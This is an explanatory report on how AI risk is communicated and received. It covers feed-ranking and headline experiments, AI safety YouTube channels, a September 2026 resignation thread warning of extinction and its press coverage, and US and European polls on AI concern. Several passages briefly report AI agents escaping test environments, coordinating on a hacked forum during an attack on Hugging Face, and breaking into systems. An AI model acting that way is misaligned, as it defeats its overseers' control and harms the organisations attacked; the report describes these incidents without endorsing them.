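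Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted opinions on current issues 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Someone who discovers an AI doomsayer or an AI enthusiast through the feed may likewise keep reading that person after switching the algorithm off. But neither switch affected how strongly people disliked the other party, so the changes in opinion were limited.

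All three sets of data also come from before X released its Grok-based system. The current feed may reward different posts.

### What is known about AI headlines and videos

Counts of AI news, such as the one by Allaham and colleagues, cover only what newsrooms published, so they don't show which headlines lost a test. None of the ranking experiments described above examined posts about AI separately.

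The evidence on AI videos is more direct but only correlational. In *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), videos about practical uses, creative work and entertainment tended to have more views, likes and comments. Controversial subjects, such as AI art and unregulated technology, attracted many comments. Highly technical videos and videos about the future tended to come from channels with fewer subscribers.

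A video about something useful that AI can do today may find a large audience without predicting doom or paradise. But the audience may be large because popular creators prefer practical subjects. The many comments on controversial videos fit the ranking example better, since a system that gives replies a high weight would favor subjects people argue about.

The most successful video from the AI safety movement was about a scenario that ends in extinction. 80,000 Hours (2025) expected its first long video, on *AI 2027*, to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, and 80,000 Hours reported in March 2026 that it had passed 10 million. The BBC World Service also had unusual success with a video about the scenario, and one YouTuber's video about it got 8.1 times their channel's average views. These examples suggest that the subject itself attracts viewers, although a search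 for successful videos would miss the failures.

The second long video by 80,000 Hours was about a real event, in which Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". By December it had 2.7 million views, less than a third as many as the *AI 2027* video, which was about an extinction scenario. However, a larger share of the people who saw its title and thumbnail clicked on it, and the average viewer watched 35% of it, compared with 29% of the *AI 2027* video. 80,000 Hours suggests that the second video got fewer views because it had a weaker ending, people shared it less, and the channel was no longer new.

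The first video also had a charming presenter, cinematic filming and support from a newsletter with 500,000 recipients. After publication, the team kept testing titles and thumbnails, which it calls "crucial", using a YouTube tool that works much like Upworthy's tests. The team also learned that dramatic words such as "dark reign" don't necessarily do better. In March 2026 the video's title was "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", a clear warning that doesn't mention death or a date.

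If people watched from the beginning, an average of 29% means that at least two-fifths of the views ended before the halfway point. Those viewers would have missed any qualification in the second half, just as readers of *AI 2027* could miss the doubts in its boxes.

### What a dollar buys on YouTube

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare AI safety channels by what they achieve for their money. GiveWell, the model for their project, is an organization that compares charities. Their measure starts with the minutes that people spend watching and adjusts for three judgments about quality:

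adjusted minutes per dollar = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ cost

"Audience" is how much it matters to reach those viewers, "fidelity" is how well the video conveys its message, and "alignment" is how much the evaluator agrees with that message. By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement.

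A reader then used their data to rank the channels by plain views per dollar. Short TikTok clips by Michaël Trazzi came first with 217. AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel that made the *AI 2027* video, had 36, and the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution had 23. Doom Debates came last with 1. Having "doom" in its name evidently doesn't guarantee a channel many viewers, although these figures depend on what each channel spent as well as on its audience.

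They also depend on disputed data. Trazzi complained that the analysis understated the viewing time of the TikTok clips by a factor of ten. Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about a decade, said it overstated his funding and left out his popular videos for another channel. He estimated that he was at least 12 times as cost-effective as the analysis showed. Errors of that size make the ranking of the channels unreliable.

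Miles is also the best example of how little a view count may reveal about a channel's influence. When Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly from San Francisco's AI circles, to name AI safety YouTubers, everyone mentioned Miles first. Three people said they worked in AI safety partly or wholly because of his videos, yet he had only 7 views per dollar in the reader's ranking. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues more generally that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it lacks good data on who watches its videos and whether they change anyone's behavior.

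The comparison also can't show whether more extreme videos attract more viewers, because nobody rated how extreme the videos were. All the channels were chosen for their work on AI safety, and none was devoted to AI's potential benefits, so the comparison can't show whether warnings attract more viewers than utopian claims do.

### The missing test of extreme claims

Someone could test extremity directly by writing four headlines for the same AI finding. The examples below are invented.

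| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | AI may replace some laboratory staff | AI may speed up some cancer research |
| Extreme | AI will make every scientist useless | AI will cure all cancer within five years |

If both extreme headlines won, the likely reason would be extremity, whereas a win for both negative ones would point to negativity, as in Upworthy's tests. The utopian headline's result is hard to predict from existing evidence. Joyful words lowered clicks at Upworthy, but the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose in 2023 made people slightly happier as well as angrier, and creative and practical AI videos did well.

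The test would need a large audience. At a click-through rate like Upworthy's average, detecting a 20% difference between two headlines would take about 30,000 displays of each. Detecting a 2.3% difference, the effect of one negative word, would take about 2 million. A big news site could manage either. For feeds, researchers could adapt the browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used to move extreme posts about AI up or down without X's cooperation. In both cases, they could also ask people afterwards what the AI system had done, since click-through rates don't measure what readers understood.

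## The September 2026 resignation thread that warned of extinction

Nobody has yet tested extreme headlines about AI in this way, but in September 2026 a warning of extinction spread on X far more widely than earlier ones had. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and gave his reasons in seven posts. The first had 169 million views within five days. Other researchers had left AI companies with much the same message and drawn far smaller audiences, so the message alone can't explain the difference.

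### What Coxon wrote

Coxon had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and only the last four months at Anthropic. A Turkish newspaper article, Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, printed all seven posts in translation. In outline, they ran:

1. Coxon had resigned. Neither company was acting responsibly, and both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that improves itself.
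2. AI systems will soon be superhuman, and able to hack anything and acquire real power.
3. "The people building AI" sincerely think that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Many senior people sound calmer in the press than they do in private.
4. Many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed the danger. People at Anthropic understand it, but they think they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly.
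5. Accepting the race is an arrogant gamble, and nobody should launch it from a private company's Slack, its internal chat.
6. The Hugging Face attack has made agreements on pace between American companies more feasible. Preventing a global race may require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.
7. Researchers at AI companies should ask themselves whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

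Most of the coverage repeated one line from the third post, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) quotes in English. The line gives no probability, and it is a claim about what other people believe, which Coxon was in a good position to know. But "the people building AI" can't mean all of them if many people at OpenAI haven't grasped the danger.

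Coxon was more measured in interviews the next day. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. On CNN, he said that today's AI doesn't threaten civilization but that its rate of improvement is terrifying, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). He had at first planned only to quit, but decided to post because he wanted his resignation to be of some use.

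### Hubinger's number and Amodei's answer

About 90 minutes after the first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added in the same post that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the post.

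Hubinger's time frame ended about six years later than Coxon's. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the risk is concentrated in some of those years, but didn't say so in the post.

The size of Hubinger's estimate was fairly ordinary. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a post on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5–10% and the average was 15–20%. Hubinger's statement stood out because of its short deadline and Hubinger's job.

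Amodei, Hubinger's chief executive, responded on September 12 with an essay of about 3,800 words, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he declined to give his own probability because a single number makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

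That is a good objection to giving a single number, but giving two would answer it. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1% if the world is careful and 30% if it is reckless. If the two paths are equally likely, the overall risk is (0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 30%), or 15.5%. If the careful path becomes 90% likely, the risk falls to 3.9%. CNN's viewers could have learned from two such estimates how much Amodei thinks a careful policy could reduce the risk, which they could not learn from "very low" and "even higher".

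Coxon and Amodei agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post published on September 13, compares their two texts. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon objected to a private company making such decisions, and paddo thinks that Amodei's plan leaves Anthropic in charge of its own speed. That is only part of the plan, which also proposes a coordinated slowdown and ways to check that companies observe it. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, quickly voiced agreement.

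Politicians responded even faster. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had been drafting one before Coxon resigned. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reports that President Trump met technology executives on September 29 and said that the United States must not lose its lead over China. The thread won politicians' attention, but three weeks later it had not persuaded the president to slow AI development.

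### How far the posts spread

The Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's reach with that of two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril".

| Post | Views | Time of count |
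|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation | 6.1 million | September 2026 |
| Sharma's resignation | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
| Coxon's first post | Over 115 million | September 9 |
| Coxon's first post | Over 150 million | September 10 |
| Coxon's first post | 169 million | September 13 |
| Hubinger's reply to Coxon | 37.2 million | About September 10 |

Sharma's post and Coxon's are the easiest to compare because view counts are available for both from about two days after posting. At that point, Coxon's had roughly 150 times as many views.

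Several reports treated these views as a count of people. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". PBS carried the story, and Fortune ran an updated version, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), with the same sentence. Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts". But a view is only one display, and nobody outside X knows how many different people saw the post.

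Most views of the thread's first post did not lead to a like, repost or reply. By September 12, the post had 167 million views, 783,000 likes, 162,000 reposts and 19,600 replies, according to the counts that Geudens (2026) reproduces in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*. That is about one like for every 213 views and one repost for every 1,030.

### Why this warning spread

The proposed explanations with the best evidence are the recent break-ins by AI systems and the support from Coxon's colleagues. Both fit the timing, but nobody has separated their effects from those of everything else that happened that week.

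The Anthropic equity Coxon forfeited explains very little of the thread's reach. He left two months before any of it would have vested, but he didn't mention this in the thread, and the first post already had 115 million views when Axios reported the forfeiture. Being an insider must have helped him, but it had helped two far more eminent people less. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, resigned in 2024.

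Coxon told Wired that his statements broke through because of "basically a question of timing" and pointed to AI models that had recently escaped their test environments, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. In the July attack on Hugging Face, thousands of OpenAI's agents had coordinated on a forum they had hacked. Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in by Claude models in the same week as the thread. The dial tests by Engagious support Coxon's explanation, since conservatives who had been unmoved by executives' warnings found future dangers more plausible after hearing about the Hugging Face attack.

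A July letter counts against that explanation. After the OpenAI models escaped, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, but nothing like September's alarm followed. One incident evidently isn't enough to make the next warning famous, though the effect may have built up as further incidents came to light between the letter and the thread.

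Coxon's resignation coincided with other AI news. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report, notes that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result the same day. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of rapidly rising machine intelligence. Noahpinion mentions the mathematics and the Hugging Face attack as possible causes of the thread's success, but concludes that the reason isn't clear.

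According to paddo, the replies explain the attention the thread received. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly kept quiet, but this time Hubinger agreed within two hours and another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their support made the thread more than one person's complaint. But Hubinger's reply had only about a quarter as many views as Coxon's post, so a large part of the audience may never have seen it. Much of the reply's own audience may also have come from Coxon's post. Hourly view counts from before and after the reply would help to test this explanation, but X hasn't published them.

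Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centers. Opposition to them became the majority view in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned, and in the first quarter local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. An audience that already distrusts AI companies may be more willing to believe the worst about them. But Lichtenberg shows only that the anger and the thread coincided, not that angry people spread the thread. Coxon never mentioned data centers, and someone who fears a higher electricity bill has no obvious reason to share a post about extinction.

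He also considers a cascade, in which people repeat a claim because others are repeating it. A small early advantage can then decide which of several similar warnings becomes famous. Coxon had such an advantage, because the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. The blogger Zvi, whom paddo quotes, describes a different process, a "preference cascade", in which people reveal what they already thought once it becomes safe to do so. That would fit Hubinger's reply if, as Coxon wrote, many senior researchers had been franker about their fears in private. Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade fits the public's reaction better, but such a cascade would not show whether the belief was true.

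X's ranking algorithm presumably amplified the thread, since it favors posts that users are likely to react to. But X had released the code for its new feed before Sharma's resignation, and Sharma's post spread far less, so the algorithm may have amplified an advantage that came from something else. The number of views that came from algorithmic recommendations is not public.

### How the news reported it

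Few reports covered all three things readers needed to know: how AI could kill people, how likely experts think that is, and whether the danger comes from today's models or later ones.

Huamani's story for the Associated Press connected the thread to the summer's break-ins, which gave readers a real example of AI escaping control. It didn't explain how a system that breaks into a company's computers might go on to kill everyone. It gave no probabilities, and it quoted Coxon's prediction of superhuman systems without addressing whether current models could do what he feared.

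Coxon was partly responsible for the missing explanation of how AI would cause extinction. He told CBS News that a very advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", but this doesn't explain why it would. *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, published by Tom's Guide, a site better known for product reviews, explained more. It said that an AI needn't be conscious or hate anyone to be dangerous, and that researchers worry about capable systems pursuing badly specified goals with access to powerful tools. It also covered the risks of AI helping with biological weapons and enabling larger cyberattacks, and included critics' objections.

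Writers had more trouble with the estimates. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* gave Hubinger's figure and a much higher one, 70%, from Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI. Both figures came from worried employees, and a reader who took them as a range and averaged them would get 40%, several times the median in the survey of researchers. The article also said Hubinger's estimate assumed no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. paddo changed Hubinger's ten-year deadline to "this decade" in the summary of an article that quotes it correctly.

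The distinction between current and future AI was easier to convey. The celebrity news site TMZ included it in its first sentence. *"AI could kill us all"*, in the Indian magazine *Open*, explained that Coxon wasn't predicting that today's chatbots would wipe anyone out, and warned that nobody could independently verify his claims about executives' private fears.

Paraphrases both strengthened and weakened Coxon's claim. The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported him as warning that the AI race "is accelerating towards human extinction by the end of the decade", omitting his "could". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described a technology that "poses existential risks to humanity" as if nobody disputed it. Huamani weakened the claim by writing that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life",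 which is probably truer than what Coxon wrote.

Some reporters challenged or clarified his claims. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* questioned his statement that no other human activity is as dangerous, citing a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake.

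### The critics of the coverage

Philip Ball complained in Prospect that reporters assume AI's builders know best. The BBC's Newsnight gave an example when Hinton told the programme that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the more important dispute is over framing, and quotes Emily Bender's criticism of "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". News coverage treats people in the industry as experts whether they promise benefits or warn of harm, while outside critics get a small space reserved for sceptics.

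Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, argues that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think but has no special knowledge of how a conflict between humans and machines would go. He blames the media for rarely making this distinction. He also defends Coxon against false claims about his career and accepts that the fear inside the companies is real.

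Forlini (2026) objects in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon offered no documents, named no culprits and described no specific decision that went wrong. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News added that Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing secret about either company. Both are right about the lack of evidence. Forlini's complaint that Coxon proposed no response to the danger is less fair, since Coxon's sixth post suggested a temporary ban. Forlini thinks the lack of detail may even help if it makes other employees feel able to speak without having to prove a case.

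Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, is much harsher, calling the episode a work of fiction on which the industry and the press collaborated. He singles out the New York Times for presenting Coxon as a brave rebel whose act would "change everything", and fairly observes that no regulation had followed two weeks later. But he also says that Coxon mainly fears that software has become sentient, and none of the seven posts mentions sentience. Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, is milder, finding that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

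### Whether the alarm is advertising

On September 10 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, asked an investment conference, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Townhall's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026) reported the remark with approval and added that Coxon had received scholarships from nonprofits funded by opponents of AI. These two suspicions conflict, because opponents of AI would be unlikely to pay to promote it. Huang also has an interest in the matter, since a pause in AI development would hurt Nvidia.

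Critics on the left make the same charge. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx considers the industry an unreliable source on its own technology. The news site Zeteo published the piece beside an essay by Nate Soares arguing that the threat is real. Bode repeats the familiar accusations of hype, protectionism and distraction, and adds that talk of doom somewhat distances executives from their own bad choices.

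Coxon had anticipated the accusation and wrote in his third post that this was "not a marketing stunt". The shares are his best evidence. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which excitement about AI in general might make more valuable, and his new fame could help him if he becomes an independent commentator, as he has considered doing. But if his aim had been money, he would have stayed two more months.

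Hubinger's reply is even harder to read as advertising. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The post drew more than 37 million views. Anthropic itself sent CBS a routine statement about its strong safeguards, as a firm worried about its image would.

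Marcus accepts that Coxon is sincere and makes a better version of the charge, based on the effects of such warnings. He writes that each time people shout that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists put in billions more. Coxon's lost shares don't refute this, since a sincere warning can still enrich the companies it criticizes. But Marcus offers no comparison that would separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products, which improved and sold well over the same years. Investors could also learn without Coxon that AI had solved a famous problem in mathematics.

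A warning may be correct even if somebody makes money from it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks researchers for trading probabilities of extinction they have no way to calculate, but it also criticizes the mostly left-leaning AI critics who dismissed the warnings as a scare tactic. Developers are building systems that act far faster than people and often do things their makers didn't intend, which is a reason for concern even without an estimate of the odds.

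Scott Alexander argues more directly for taking the danger seriously in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker, a psychologist, holds that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any mind has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that if later models keep improving, one of them will eventually exceed people. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI will stop short of human ability, but it doesn't answer Marcus, who expects superintelligence eventually and wants to know why it would try to kill everyone and how it would succeed.

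## What polls show about public concern and understanding

The view counts for Coxon's thread can't show whether anyone became more worried or better informed. Polls can show a change in worry if pollsters asked the same question before and after. But most surveys about AI are snapshots, and comparable data over many years are rare, according to Our World in Data, a site that charts long-term trends.

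### Questions that pollsters have repeated

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked more than 20,000 people in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a 2024 survey with the same wording, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) includes a result from last spring.

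| Fieldwork | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27 to December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 31 to April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The dip in 2024 is too large to be due to chance alone, but by spring 2026 concern had returned to its starting level. *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller both appeared in those three years, and neither had a visible effect on the overall level of concern.

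The total can hide changes within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The September warnings may not explain the rise among liberals, because a similar shift had already happened on a broader question. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that the share of liberal Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026. Among conservative Republicans, it fell by 14 points. Pew did its 2026 interviews from June 22 to 28, ten weeks before Coxon resigned.

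Fear of extinction may have risen at a different time. If it had already risen 19 points among liberals by April, the overall figure should have risen too, unless moderates had become less worried. So some of the increase may have come after April, but comparing 2023 with 2026 doesn't show which month.

Democrats only recently became the more worried party. In 2021, Republicans were more worried about AI, by 45% to 31%. The parties were level in 2025, and Clearer Thinking, which studied 16 concerns about AI that October, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. By June 2026, Democrats were more worried, by 56% to 49%. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had also risen, from 58% in 2024 to 75%, so their change of mind wasn't only about catastrophe. Trump's support for fast AI development may have pushed Democrats away from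 the technology, though Pew's figures don't show whether it did.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread and the first widely reported warnings of extinction appeared. Since then, concern has kept rising only among adults under 30. Gallup (2026), which asked a different question, found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

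The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed Americans in February–March and June–July 2026, interviewing 1,241 of them both times. Across the two full samples, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, more than chance would explain. General pessimism about AI evidently did not rise with it, since the share expecting AI to affect the country badly went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be chance.

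### Before and after September 8

The closest polls before and after the thread are from Reuters/Ipsos. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36% of Americans said in August that AI was having a negative impact on society. The share was 39% in a four-day poll that ended on September 20, the highest since the series began in March.

Such a small change is weak evidence. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of up to four points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. The question was also about AI's present effect on society, so someone could have become very afraid of extinction on September 9 without changing their answer.

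In results published on September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from a poll published on March 30. YouGov's reports point more clearly to a rise in concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of September 18 to 21, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. Worry about AI probably rose in September, while general opinions of the technology probably moved much less than the news coverage might suggest.

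Even a large rise would be hard to attribute to one thread, because July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's mathematics result and Amodei's essay could all have contributed. The London firm Public First interviewed people for a Politico poll over three days starting September 13. In that time, Trump called the risk of extinction a hoax, and Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon headlined a forum on AI in Washington. Common Dreams reported the forum alongside the poll's results.

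Comparing people who saw the thread with people who didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone who follows AI news on X probably had stronger opinions to begin with. Many people who never saw the thread must also have heard the wider story, since 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. A better comparison would need a poll that happened to be running from, say, September 5 to 11, so that researchers could compare people interviewed on the 10th with similar people interviewed on the 6th. July's attack couldn't explain a difference between those two groups, although the mathematics still could.

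Politico's poll also asked French adults about the warnings themselves. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that 49.2% thought AI company employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe in the danger, while 25.4% thought the warnings were marketing. In the United States, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible if people distrust executives but trust employees, or if they find a warning more believable when the person giving it has a reason not to.

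### Why the numbers differ so much

Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI's effect on society was negative. A few weeks later, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 18-point gap probably comes from how many people gave an opinion, not from a change in opinion. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, whereas 99% of those in the ABC poll said AI was good or bad. Gallup also found 39%, and its figure is low for a similar reason, since another 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

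Polls about catastrophe vary even more. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the American results of the Politico survey, in which 2,064 adults rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* covers an earlier poll about AI taking control of people.

| Poll | Time in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | February 28 to March 2 | Extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% |
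| YouGov | March 31 to April 2 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Politico | September 13 to 15 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News and Washington Post | October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

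The same person could be counted in one of these totals but not another without changing their mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They might tell Quinnipiac they are somewhat concerned, since 10% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. They might tell Politico the risk is "moderate", which would put them in the 63%. But they might well not tell ABC it is "high", which would leave them out of the 33%.

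Much of the gap between Politico's and ABC's headline figures comes from which answers each one includes. In Politico's results, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%, close to ABC's 33%. Quinnipiac's figure is the highest partly because people could agree that AI might "potentially" threaten survival without expecting it to destroy humanity.

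The research organization Rethink Priorities (2023), which polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023, pointed out that "concerned" can mean thinking an outcome is likely, thinking it would be terrible, or feeling anxious about it. It asked about likelihood separately and gave a time limit. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov had recently asked a similar question with no time limit, and 44% had called extinction at least somewhat likely. Because the questions differed, both the 9% and the 44% could be quoted accurately.

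Wording may also determine which party appears more worried. In the Fox News poll, the most worried groups included very conservative voters (63%) and Republicans (58%). Later in the year, YouGov found liberals more worried than conservatives. Being ruled by a machine may bother conservatives more than extinction does, or liberals may have become more worried than conservatives between the two polls.

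Polls differ in similar ways when they ask what to do about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews from September 16 to 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Yet 30% told Quinnipiac that American companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while another 47% preferred to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48% favored a pause and 31% favored continuing. Politico reported answers only for pausing, continuing and not knowing, so people who wanted slower progress had to choose one of those.

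Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. People would like to develop AI safely and stay ahead of other countries, but when respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had to choose, 73% said safe development mattered more and 23% said staying ahead did.

### Where AI ranks among people's worries

Extinction ranks low even among AI risks. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% of greater inequality, and 33% of extinction. In YouGov's April poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 45% about lost jobs, and 18% about the end of the human race. If talk of extinction were distracting people from present harms, they would presumably be more worried about extinction than about those harms.

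Salience is a stricter measure of concern, because respondents have to choose AI over issues such as rent, health care and war, often without the pollster mentioning it. The survey that the AI Futures Project uses to track AI's salience had shown no progress by the middle of 2026, even though half the country was already more concerned than excited about AI.

Other measures help explain that gap. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 72% of Americans said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Asked to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Nuclear war still led in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where 55% picked it when allowed up to three causes.

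Public concern appears much higher when polls ask people to rate importance. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents didn't have to choose between the two. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, in a discussion of polling published by The Argument, feared that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters.

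*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on political messages with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed them and offered them three real petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the petition that asked for both support for the technology and protection for workers, 36% chose the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. This is a rare sign that a balanced message can draw the most support when people have to act, although the petitions also differed in what they demanded.

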